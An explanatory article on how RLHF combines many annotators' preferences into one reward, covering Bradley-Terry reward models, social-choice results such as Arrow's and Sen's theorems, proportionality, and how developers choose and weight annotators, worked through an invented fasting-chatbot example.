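# Combining human preferences in reinforcement learning: fair weight for groups, diversity of views and a coherent ranking

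## How many people's preferences become one reward, and the three goals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It suits tasks where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance, but most people can say which of two attempts is better. Developers of language models use it after a first stage of training on large amounts of text, to make the system more helpful and less harmful. The people who supply the judgments, called annotators, often disagree.

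Training still needs a single signal, so a procedure has to combine many people's preferences into one. Whoever designs that procedure also decides whose preferences prevail. Scholars have studied this problem in elections since the eighteenth century through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should draw on this theory when deciding whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. Three goals recur in this work: giving each group of annotators fair weight, preserving the range of views and producing a coherent ranking.

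### From comparisons to a policy

A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt, such as a user's question, and an annotator says which is better. Comparing responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a tutorial for statisticians. For InstructGPT, an influential early model, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

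From these comparisons developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response one number. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a small one that computes a single score. To fit the scores they need an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. For a given prompt, it sets the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ at

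P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With n comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator passed over, it minimises the loss

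L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

This formula does not include the annotator's identity. When many people compare the same pair, the loss depends on them only through the pooled preference p, the fraction who prefer y to y′. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) writes p as an average of individual probabilities, each computed from one annotator's own rewards. For a single pair, the best-fitting reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)). If 60% prefer y, that is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With three or more responses, each response must keep the same reward in every pair, so there may be no set of rewards that matches every pooled preference.

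The last stage changes the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the trained system is a policy, written π. Developers want high-reward responses to become more likely. But the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that maximises it without restraint can end up exploiting its mistakes. They therefore maximise

(average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

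Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one (it is zero when the two are identical). A larger τ penalizes this movement more heavily. At the optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(y)/τ).

Take two responses that start out equally likely, with the reward gap of 0.41 that a 60–40 split produces. At τ = 1 the policy gives them 60% and 40%. At τ = 0.1 the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the response that 40% of annotators preferred keeps less than 2% of the probability. The reward model had the split exactly right, and it disappeared in the optimisation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn for this reason that aggregation errors which look minor in the reward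 model can grow large in the policy. (They multiply the KL term by 1/β, so a large β in their notation corresponds to a small τ.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still pools the comparisons and relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also combines people's preferences, though less visibly.

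### When disagreement is noise, and when it is not

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for disagreement because it gives probabilities. The usual interpretation is that one true reward exists, every annotator perceives it imperfectly, and two annotators differ because at least one of them made a mistake. Conitzer and colleagues attribute this assumption to RLHF methods in general. Halpern and colleagues add that it makes annotators interchangeable, so it matters how many people answer but not who they are. Early in the use of RLHF on language, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already acknowledged that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially between similar outputs.

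The reading is right for some questions. Suppose annotators check whether a response gets a date wrong, and each is correct 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then correct 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, and accuracy keeps rising as more annotators are added.

Whether that argument applies depends on the annotators' role, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines. Annotators may stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would have, and then a designer can treat dissent as noise. They may give evidence about a fact, where majority voting makes sense for the reason above. They may also give evidence about what a community thinks, and then the spread of answers is what should be measured. Or they may represent the population, with some authority to decide, and then how to combine their answers is a question of fairness.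 When annotators give evidence of a community's views or represent the population, a dissenting answer is not a mistake for the procedure to correct.

When people's values differ, adding annotators only measures the split more precisely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The customers answered accurately, but students who need the grant lose information that bears on whether they can afford college, and more answers from the same customers would not fix this. The researchers call income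 "hidden context" because it affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks responses by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory defined below.

Much of the disagreement in real datasets seems to be of this kind. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the previously unreleased individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Setting aside pairs where everyone's preference was slight, annotators disagreed on the better response in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed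 or minded less than others, contributed to 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that carelessness explains most dissent.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases, a figure that is high partly because a one-point difference counts as disagreement and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. Differences between groups are better evidence of real disagreement, because random errors would not correlate with gender or ethnicity. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated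 them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

But people within each group also often disagreed. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The data therefore mixes noise with real differences of opinion, including differences among people with the same background. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model for separating error from genuine disagreement, and warns that methods that equate consensus with correctness risk discarding valid labels from minority groups.

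Training data often don't record disagreement between labellers. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most comparisons received only one label, to keep costs down. When several people label a pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a 55–45 split gets the same label as a 95–5 split. Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding, before any fitting, whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust compromise.

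### A case with three groups

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how long a healthy adult can safely go without food. Response A answers directly, response B answers with medical cautions, and response C declines and recommends a doctor. The population divides into three groups, and everyone in a group ranks the responses the same way. Each group makes up the same share of the annotators as of the population.

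| Group | Share | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | A > B > C |
| 2 | 25% | B > C > A |
| 3 | 20% | C > B > A |

Adding the groups together gives the pooled preferences. Only group 1 prefers A to either B or C, so A wins both comparisons 55 to 45. Groups 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so B beats C 80 to 20.

| Share preferring the response on the left | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% |
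| B | 45% | – | 80% |
| C | 45% | 20% | – |

### Fair weight

Fair weight concerns how much each judgment counts as an input, before the judgments are combined. At least three weighting rules could be called fair. Weighting *per person* counts every annotator equally, so a group's influence depends on how many of its members the developer recruited. Weighting *per group* gives every group the same influence, whatever its size. Weighting *by population share* gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the population, however many annotators it has.

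The choice of weights can change whether A or B wins. The case weights groups by their share of the population, and because its annotators mirror the population, counting each person equally gives the same result, 55 to 45 for A. If the developer had instead recruited 80 annotators from group 1 and 10 from each of the others, counting each person equally would put A ahead by 80 to 20. With equal weight per group, B beats A by two groups to one. Coyne observes that when a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences, there may be grounds to weight by group membership if the annotators give evidence or hold authority, but hardly any if they merely stand in for the designers.

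### Diversity of views

Diversity concerns the policy. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from two responses that are almost tied. If slightly more than half the people prefer one of them, a policy that simply maximises reward, with no KL term, produces that response every time, and a handful of changed minds would flip its behaviour completely. They propose a floor for every view instead. Let w(y) be the share of people who rank response y first. A policy satisfies α-proportionality, for some α above 0 and at most 1, if

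π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y.

In this case, w is 55% for A, 25% for B and 20% for C. With α = 1 these floors add up to 100%, so the only policy that qualifies produces each response with a probability equal to its share of first choices. This is equivalent to drawing one person at random and producing that person's favourite, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. With α = 0.5 the floors fall to 27.5%, 12.5% and 10%, and the designer can distribute the other half of the probability freely. A policy that always produces A fails for every positive α because it never produces B or C.

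Strict proportionality can also look odd because its definition counts only first choices. At α = 1, the chatbot declines to answer one time in five, although 80% of people prefer B to a refusal.

Diversity can be defined in other ways. α-proportionality is a form of *distributional* pluralism, which means matching a model's outputs to the spread of values in a population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also uses distributional pluralism, but names *Overton* and *steerable* pluralism as alternatives that may be equally valuable elsewhere. An Overton-pluralistic system presents several reasonable answers together, and a steerable one takes on a particular perspective on request. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), which studies how to represent a large collection of rankings by a few, introduces three axioms for proportional representation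 alone. α-proportionality is practical because anyone who knows the shares of first choices and the policy's probabilities can check it by division.

### A coherent ranking

A ranking is complete if, for any two responses, it places one above the other or ties them. It is transitive if, whenever it places response A above B and B above C, it also places A above C. The economist Kenneth Arrow required collective preferences to have both properties in his 1951 impossibility theorem.

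A reward model gives every option a number, so its ranking is always complete and transitive. This goal becomes difficult only when the ranking must also agree with majority preferences, which can contradict each other. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. A majority prefers X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10) and Z to X (15 to 8). This is a Condorcet cycle, and every possible ranking of the three options contradicts at least one majority.

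Voting rules break the cycle in different ways. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, ranks X first. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, ranks Y first. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first-place vote and one for a second-place vote, ranks Z first.

Because of such cycles, many authors settle for a weaker demand, which is that a procedure that respects majorities should put the Condorcet winner first if there is one. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. In the fasting case, A is the Condorcet winner because it wins both of its comparisons. The majorities there contain no cycle and yield the ranking A > B > C.

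The Borda score uses the same pairwise table differently. It is a response's average win rate against the other responses:

- A: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.625
- C: (0.45 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.325

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the older version with points, in which each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice of m options, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero. Dividing an option's average points by m − 1 gives its win rate. Halpern and colleagues take the average over the responses that annotators see in comparisons, so a developer who shows some responses more often than others changes the scores.

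The Borda ranking is B > A > C, so Borda picks B while majority rule picks A, and both rules counted the same people correctly. The case for A is that 55% of the population would choose it over either alternative, and the case for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability in this way, and they report the classic complaint that it can prefer a bland answer to a distinctive one with strong supporters and strong opponents. B's lead also depends entirely on its 80 to 20 win over C, which only a fifth of the population ranks first. If the chatbot had never produced C, A would lead B by 55 to 45 under either rule.

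## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majority rule can produce a cycle, and the Borda score can let people's views of C decide between A and B. Arrow proved that a rule can avoid both faults only if the designer gives up something else.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take each annotator's complete ranking of the responses and return one collective ranking. He asked five things of such a rule:

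- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every combination of rankings that annotators might submit.
- *Coherence.* The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- *Unanimity.* If every annotator prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of A and B depends only on how each annotator orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
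- *No dictator.* There is no annotator whose preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else thinks.

With at least three responses and a finite number of annotators, no rule meets all five.

Independence is the condition that most needs a defence, and the fasting case provides one. Suppose group 2 decides that a refusal (C) is worse than a direct answer (A), so its ranking changes from B > C > A to B > A > C. Everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before, and A still beats B by 55 to 45. But A now beats C by 80 to 20, which raises A's Borda score from 0.55 to 0.675 and puts it ahead of B, which stays at 0.625. This is awkward in reward learning, because C is in the comparison only if the model happened to generate it.

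A reward model always gives a coherent ranking, so by Arrow's theorem it must break some other condition. Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, so it breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### A short proof for majority rule

A special case that keeps independence and coherence but replaces the ban on dictators with three stronger requirements shows the source of the conflict. *Equal treatment of people* means that the result stays the same when two annotators swap rankings. *Equal treatment of responses* means that relabelling the responses relabels the result in the same way. *Responsiveness* means that if A is tied with or ahead of B, and one annotator switches from preferring B to preferring A, then A is strictly ahead.

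The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that for two responses only majority rule meets these three demands. Suppose n annotators each prefer either A or B. Equal treatment of people means that only the number who prefer A matters. Suppose also that k annotators, more than half, prefer A, but the rule does not put A ahead. Then B is level or ahead with only n − k supporters. Equal treatment of responses means that A would also be level or ahead with n − k supporters. If annotators then switched to A one at a time until it had k supporters, responsiveness would put A strictly ahead at the first switch and keep it there, which contradicts the assumption. So the response with more supporters always leads, and equal numbers give a tie.

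The argument extends to longer lists because independence requires the order of A and B to depend only on the annotators' views of A and B. The rule therefore has to follow the majority on every pair.

Suppose a third of the annotators rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A rule that follows these majorities has to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking can do.

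This result is weaker than Arrow's because it assumes more. A rule that counts a doctor's judgment twice violates equal treatment of people, and a rule that puts a refusal first unless two thirds of annotators object violates equal treatment of responses. May's argument doesn't apply to either rule, but Arrow's does, so weighting some annotators more heavily than others doesn't avoid Arrow's result.

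The usual proof of Arrow's theorem relies on the same three rankings. A set of annotators is decisive if the collective ranking follows them on every pair about which they all agree. By unanimity, the set of all annotators is decisive. Suppose a decisive set is split into two parts, S and T, where S ranks A > B > C, T ranks B > C > A, and everyone else ranks C > A > B. S and T both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking has B above C. If it also has A above C, S has prevailed over everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, B must be above A, and T has prevailed over everyone else on that pair.

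If a set of annotators prevails on one pair when everyone else disagrees, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose it prevails on A over B. Let its members rank A > B > C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The combined ranking then has A above B, and B above C by unanimity, so A is above C however the others order A and C. The same reasoning covers the remaining pairs. Either S or T is therefore decisive, and splitting the decisive set repeatedly leaves a single annotator, who is a dictator.

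### Sen's paradox, and both theorems in reward learning

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that two conditions can conflict even when neither independence nor a transitive ranking is required. The first is that at least two people each have the final say over some choice in their own private life. The second is that society never picks an outcome when everyone prefers a particular alternative to it. For some combinations of preferences, society cannot meet both conditions.

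Stanford's chapter gives the classic example. Prude and Lewd have one copy of a controversial book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude gets to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd likewise gets to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so each of the three outcomes ranks below another.

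The paradox depends on what Stanford's chapter calls nosy preferences, which are preferences about what happens to other people. If each man cared only about what he himself read, each could have his way. Nosy preferences about chatbots are common, since many people don't want a chatbot to tell strangers how to build a bomb.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF, with annotators as the voters. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train a model while respecting democratic norms. Two companies whose annotators have the same preferences might therefore produce different models, so he recommended that developers publish their voting rule along with the model. He concluded from Sen's theorem that a democratic procedure can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one annotator, and he advised developers to build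 models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody.

Publishing the rule is good advice even without Arrow's theorem, because the fasting case shows that the choice of rule can decide the winner. But Mishra's other conclusions go further than the theorems. Arrow and Sen each proved that every rule of the kind they considered fails for some combination of preferences. It doesn't follow that these rules fail for every combination, or that any system trained by RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension".

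Two of his examples also contain slips. To illustrate Sen's paradox, he has two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One ranks them 3 > 1 > 2 and the other 2 > 3 > 1. The collective ranking 2 > 3 > 1 respects every right he assigns and the annotators' one shared preference, for 3 over 1, so this example produces no contradiction, unlike the story of the book. In another example, 30% of annotators rank X > Y > Z, 45% Y > Z > X and 25% Z > X > Y, and he writes that plurality selects X while majority rule selects Y. Plurality actually selects Y, which has the most first choices. Majority rule selects no winner, because 55% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X.

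### When annotators misreport

The results so far assume that every annotator answers honestly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved, in 1973 and 1975, that annotators can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. If a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three responses can win, then either the rule has a dictator or there is some situation where an annotator gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

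In the fasting case, for example, B wins under Borda by 0.625 to A's 0.55, although group 1 prefers A. If group 1 annotators making up 30% of the population falsely report A > C > B, B's score drops to 0.475 and A wins. But if all of group 1 does this, C, the response it likes least, wins with 0.60. The theorem concerns one annotator at a time, and here a single false report changes the winner only when the share of false reports is right at the tipping point of 15%. The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise in practice.

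Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more responses, letting a rule choose the winner by lottery adds only one option, random dictatorship. This rule draws one annotator at random, possibly with unequal chances, and selects that annotator's favourite response. The theorem requires that nobody can ever raise the expected value of the outcome, as they judge it, by misreporting their preferences, and that a response has no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other response to it.

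### Diversity against majority rule

Random dictatorship produces the Condorcet winner only some of the time, a drawback that every proportional rule shares. Kim and colleagues call a rule Condorcet-consistent if it produces the Condorcet winner with probability 1 whenever there is one. They proved that no α-proportional rule is Condorcet-consistent, however small α is (Proposition 4.13).

The proof needs only two responses, A and B. If 51% of annotators prefer A and 49% prefer B, then A is the Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency requires π(A) = 1 and π(B) = 0. Proportionality requires π(B) ≥ 0.49α, which is more than zero, so no policy can satisfy both conditions.

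This conflict arises without a cycle or misreporting, so it is more basic than Arrow's. It is also easier to reduce, because the proof depends on requiring the Condorcet winner to be chosen with certainty. If w is the winner's share of first choices, a policy that respects the floors can still choose it with probability up to 1 − α(1 − w). At α = 0.1, the limit is 95.1% for A in the 51–49 split and 95.5% in the fasting case. A designer who only wants the Condorcet winner to be the most likely response can always achieve this at α = 0.5 by giving it half the probability and dividing the other half among all responses in proportion to first choices.

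The proposition shows a conflict between guaranteeing the minority a share and guaranteeing that the majority's choice appears every time. Diversity is still compatible with a coherent ranking. A reward model fitted to the 51–49 split ranks A first, and at τ = 1 the policy can still preserve the split, as it did with 60–40.

### Do the theorems apply to reward learning?

Most of these results come from the study of elections, where voters rank a short, fixed list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how reward learning differs. The number of possible responses is practically unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not resemble the population. The learned reward function must also score responses nobody has judged, so researchers usually assess it by how well it generalises, whereas voting theorists assess a rule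 by the conditions it satisfies.

Some of those conditions, such as the requirement that a response ranked first by a majority must win, have no clear counterpart in reward learning. Dai and Fleisig also think false reports matter less when there are very many responses and the output is a score. They warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work, because the conditions worth requiring depend on the decision.

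Arrow's theorem still applies when the data is sparse. If annotators have rankings, those rankings determine all their pairwise choices, so a procedure that uses only comparisons is a special case of one that uses full rankings.

Dai and Fleisig avoid Arrow's result by assuming that the designer can learn how strongly each person feels, on a common scale. They describe each prompt and response by numerical features, and each annotator by the weights they put on those features, so that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum. Their version of unanimity requires that if every annotator's reward for A exceeds their reward for B by more than ε, the reward model's does as well. Their version of Condorcet consistency requires the same when the annotators' average gap exceeds ε. A reward model that averages the annotators' weights meets both definitions, but it can overrule the majority. If 55%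 prefer A by one unit and 45% prefer B by three, the average favours B by 0.8.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) showed that the problem also persists when a large random sample stands in for the population. In Qiu's model, a procedure receives randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, such as a prompt with several possible responses. Unanimity and independence must hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. The ban on dictators holds automatically, because the procedure has no information about who each person is. Qiu also requires convergence, meaning that the procedure settles on one order for any two options unless the population is split exactly in half between them.

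No procedure can meet these conditions for every population if each issue has three or more responses and the procedure may return any collective ranking. Qiu's proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, with identical preferences within each block, so that no two responses can tie. By convergence, the procedure then behaves like an ordinary voting rule as the sample grows, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. More data removes the sampling error but not the conflict between the conditions.

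Better results are possible when each issue has only two possible responses. In that case, choosing the policy that agrees with the most sampled judgments comes close to the best agreement any available policy could reach in the whole population. A more complex set of policies requires a larger sample.

Qiu also considered models that can't express every combination of rankings. The order "u above v" is *privileged* if, whenever the model can express a set of rankings with v above u, it can also express the same set with the two swapped. If privileged orders form a cycle through three or more responses, a version of the impossibility still holds. A model with a strong default response may have no such cycle, because it can always move towards its default but not always away from it. Without such a cycle, Qiu proved only that *some* sets of policies avoid the impossibility, and it is an open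 question whether all do. A designer who relied on this would let the model's built-in tendencies settle part of the disagreement.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the broader claim that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse values, computationally tractable and robust to attacks or changed conditions all at once. They call this the Alignment Trilemma. They say they prove that the number of operations needed for high levels of representativeness and robustness grows exponentially with the dimension of the context. But the paper contains definitions and an "informal" statement of the trilemma, and does not derive the bound. In the limitations section, they describe their calculations as "complexity sketches" based on worst-case reasoning, and they have no empirical test.

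The researchers' definition of representativeness also fits the word poorly. It measures the gap between the population's average valuation of a policy and the reward model's estimate of that average. A policy that 99% of people like and 1% find intolerable counts as perfectly representative if the estimate is right. If valuations run from 0 to 1, about 18,500 randomly chosen people are enough to measure the average for one given policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Learning a good policy takes more data than checking one, but the researchers don't justify their figure of 10 to 100 million samples for global representation. They do make a plausible case that developers trade these goals against each other, and they sensibly ask developers to document which one they relaxed.

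### Ways out, and what they cost

Borda violates independence but satisfies a weaker form of it, which Stanford's chapter states for rules that pick a winner. If every annotator keeps A and B in the same order, with the same number of responses between them, the winner can't change from one to the other. When group 2 moved C out from between B and A, that number fell from one to zero, so the weaker condition permits the change of winner. The economist Eric Maskin argued in 2025 that Arrow's version is stricter than necessary. He proved that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition together with Arrow's other conditions, May's conditions, and a mild consistency requirement.

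A drawback of Borda scoring is that adding a response can change which of the others wins. Suppose the chatbot generates a slightly clumsier version of A, which everyone ranks directly below A. A's Borda score rises to 0.70 and B's falls to 0.57, so the redundant response makes A the winner.

The impossibility theorems can also be avoided when people's rankings are *single-peaked*. In the fasting case, responses A, B and C lie on a line from most direct to most cautious. Each group has a favourite and likes the other responses less the further they lie from it in either direction. When all annotators have single-peaked rankings on the same line, majority rule gives a coherent ranking, apart from ties, and puts the median annotator's favourite first. With three responses, the cycle can't occur because it has each response coming last for a third of the annotators, and the middle response is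 never anyone's last choice. Choosing the median annotator's favourite also gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. In the fasting case, that favourite is A because group 1 makes up more than half the population.

But a designer can't make people's rankings single-peaked. Someone who ranks a hedged answer below both a plain answer and a refusal doesn't have a single-peaked ranking on the line from plain answer to refusal. Responses that differ in length, tone and accuracy may not fit on any single line, so whether the impossibility theorems can be avoided this way depends on the data.

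Arrow's framework uses only which option an annotator prefers, not how strongly. If annotators could report strength of preference on a common scale, ranking the options by their total scores would satisfy Arrow's other conditions. In the fasting case, B would overtake A if the 45% who prefer B cared, on average, more than 1.22 times as much as the 55% who prefer A. But nobody can check whether one person's "much better" equals another's, and people who want their option to win have a reason to exaggerate.

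Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between A and B then depends on the best and worst responses on the list, which violates independence again. The rewards of a Bradley-Terry model don't supply the missing information either, because they reflect how many annotators prefer a response, not how strongly.

Lotteries avoid having to name a winner. Faced with the three-way cycle, a policy can produce each response a third of the time and treat all three groups alike. In return, users who ask the same question get different answers, some of them unpopular. Random dictatorship also needs information that comparisons don't contain, as Kim and colleagues show with two invented populations:

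| Population | Rankings | First choices for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups | A > B > C, B > A > C, C > A > B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two unequal groups | A > B > C (two thirds), C > B > A (one third) | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

Two populations can have the same pairwise preferences, with two thirds of people preferring A to B, two thirds preferring A to C and two thirds preferring B to C, even if B is the favourite of a third of people in one population and of nobody in the other. Proportionality requires B to appear a third of the time in the first and never in the second, but a procedure that uses only the pairwise figures can't distinguish the two. The designer has to ask annotators directly for their favourites or accept a weaker form of proportionality.

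Developers can also keep several policies and match them to users, which is close to what Mishra recommends. This works well where people care only about the answers they receive. Somebody must still decide who gets which policy, and each policy needs enough annotators who share the relevant views. Nosy preferences are a problem here too. Suppose group 3 wants the chatbot to refuse because a direct answer about fasting might harm a stranger with an eating disorder. Giving group 3 a more cautious chatbot won't satisfy it, because group 1 will still receive response A.

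## Choose whose judgments count and how much each group weighs

Arrow, Sen and Gibbard all took the list of voters as given. In an election, the law decides who may vote and gives each voter one ballot. A developer who trains a model on human judgments has to decide whose judgments to use and how much weight each person gets. Developers often make these choices by default, using judgments from whoever accepts the work and giving the most weight to those who complete the most comparisons.

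### What the annotators are for

The right weights depend on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have: extension (standing in for the designers), evidence or authority.

Under *extension*, the developer should hire people who judge as the designers do, test them against the designers' own answers and overrule them when their answers differ. Each group's share of the population doesn't matter here, and it isn't a problem if the annotators resemble the designers.

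When annotators supply *evidence*, the weights depend on what the evidence is about. For a fact, such as the medical risks of fasting, the developer should look for people who know the subject. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of relevant differences. Diversity matters more for spotting harm. An annotator who has recovered from an eating disorder may notice a danger in response A that most people miss, and weighting by population share would give that warning too little influence. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the pool should be representative of that community.

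*Authority* is the most demanding. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no standing to decide what a chatbot tells everyone else. A group may have that standing if the developer selects it at random, or so that it represents the population, and agrees to accept its decisions. One objection is that annotators can't be independent of a developer who writes their instructions and supervises their work. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. This reply holds only if the developer keeps its distance too. If it discards the decisions it dislikes, its annotators are only giving advice. Equal weight per person is a natural starting point under authority, though some people think minorities should have more influence than their numbers would give them.

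How a developer should check annotators' work also depends on their role. High agreement between annotators is a good sign if they are copying the designers' judgments or reporting a fact, but it doesn't measure quality if they represent a population that disagrees. In that case, removing annotators for dissenting would remove the information the developer wanted.

Annotators need to know which role they have. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the extension role, and asking "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" suggests the authority role. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to ensure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but this leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If so, some disagreement in preference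 data comes from different readings of the question, and no choice of weights can remove it.

One prompt can call for several roles, so Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on separate qualities. In the fasting case, people with medical knowledge could check the facts, a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should answer at all, and the company could set the tone. The developer would still have to decide how much each set of judgments counts towards the final reward. Coyne accepts that the proposal doesn't settle this, but points out that any single reward already includes such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it.

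### What developers have disclosed

Coyne's survey of published training methods shows how differently developers have treated their annotators. OpenAI's researchers openly treated annotators as an extension of their own judgment. They wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and removed only a small number for very poor work. DeepMind, also in 2022, asked annotators whether a response broke specific rules, such as a rule against giving financial advice. Coyne reads both Anthropic and DeepMind as treating annotators' judgments as evidence.

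Coyne's clearest examples of authority are research proposals, such as "jury learning", in which whoever deploys a classifier chooses which groups decide its output and in what proportions.

The developers' papers describe early systems, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies do in 2026. They still show why a developer should disclose how it selected annotators as well as how it weighted them. Suppose a developer screens out applicants who disagree with it, then weights the rest by population share. Each group has the right total weight, but its only representatives are members who agreed with the developer. Coyne warns that a developer that describes such a process as public input may seem to have passed on responsibility that it still holds.

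### Four weighting schemes

The earlier discussion of fairness covered three weighting rules: per person, per group and by population share. A developer who pools all the data and minimises the loss is using a fourth, equal weight per *comparison*.

The four differ in the fasting case if two of its assumptions change. The annotators still divide 55/25/20 between groups 1, 2 and 3, but the population now divides 40/35/25. Group 3's annotators also work full time, and each judges six times as many comparisons as an annotator in either other group, spread evenly over the three pairs.

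| Equal weight | Weight of groups 1, 2, 3 | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Majority ranking | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| per comparison | 27.5%, 12.5%, 60% | 27.5% | 40% | C > B > A | C > B > A |
| per person | 55%, 25%, 20% | 55% | 80% | A > B > C | B > A > C |
| per group | 33.3% each | 33.3% | 66.7% | B > C > A | B > C > A |
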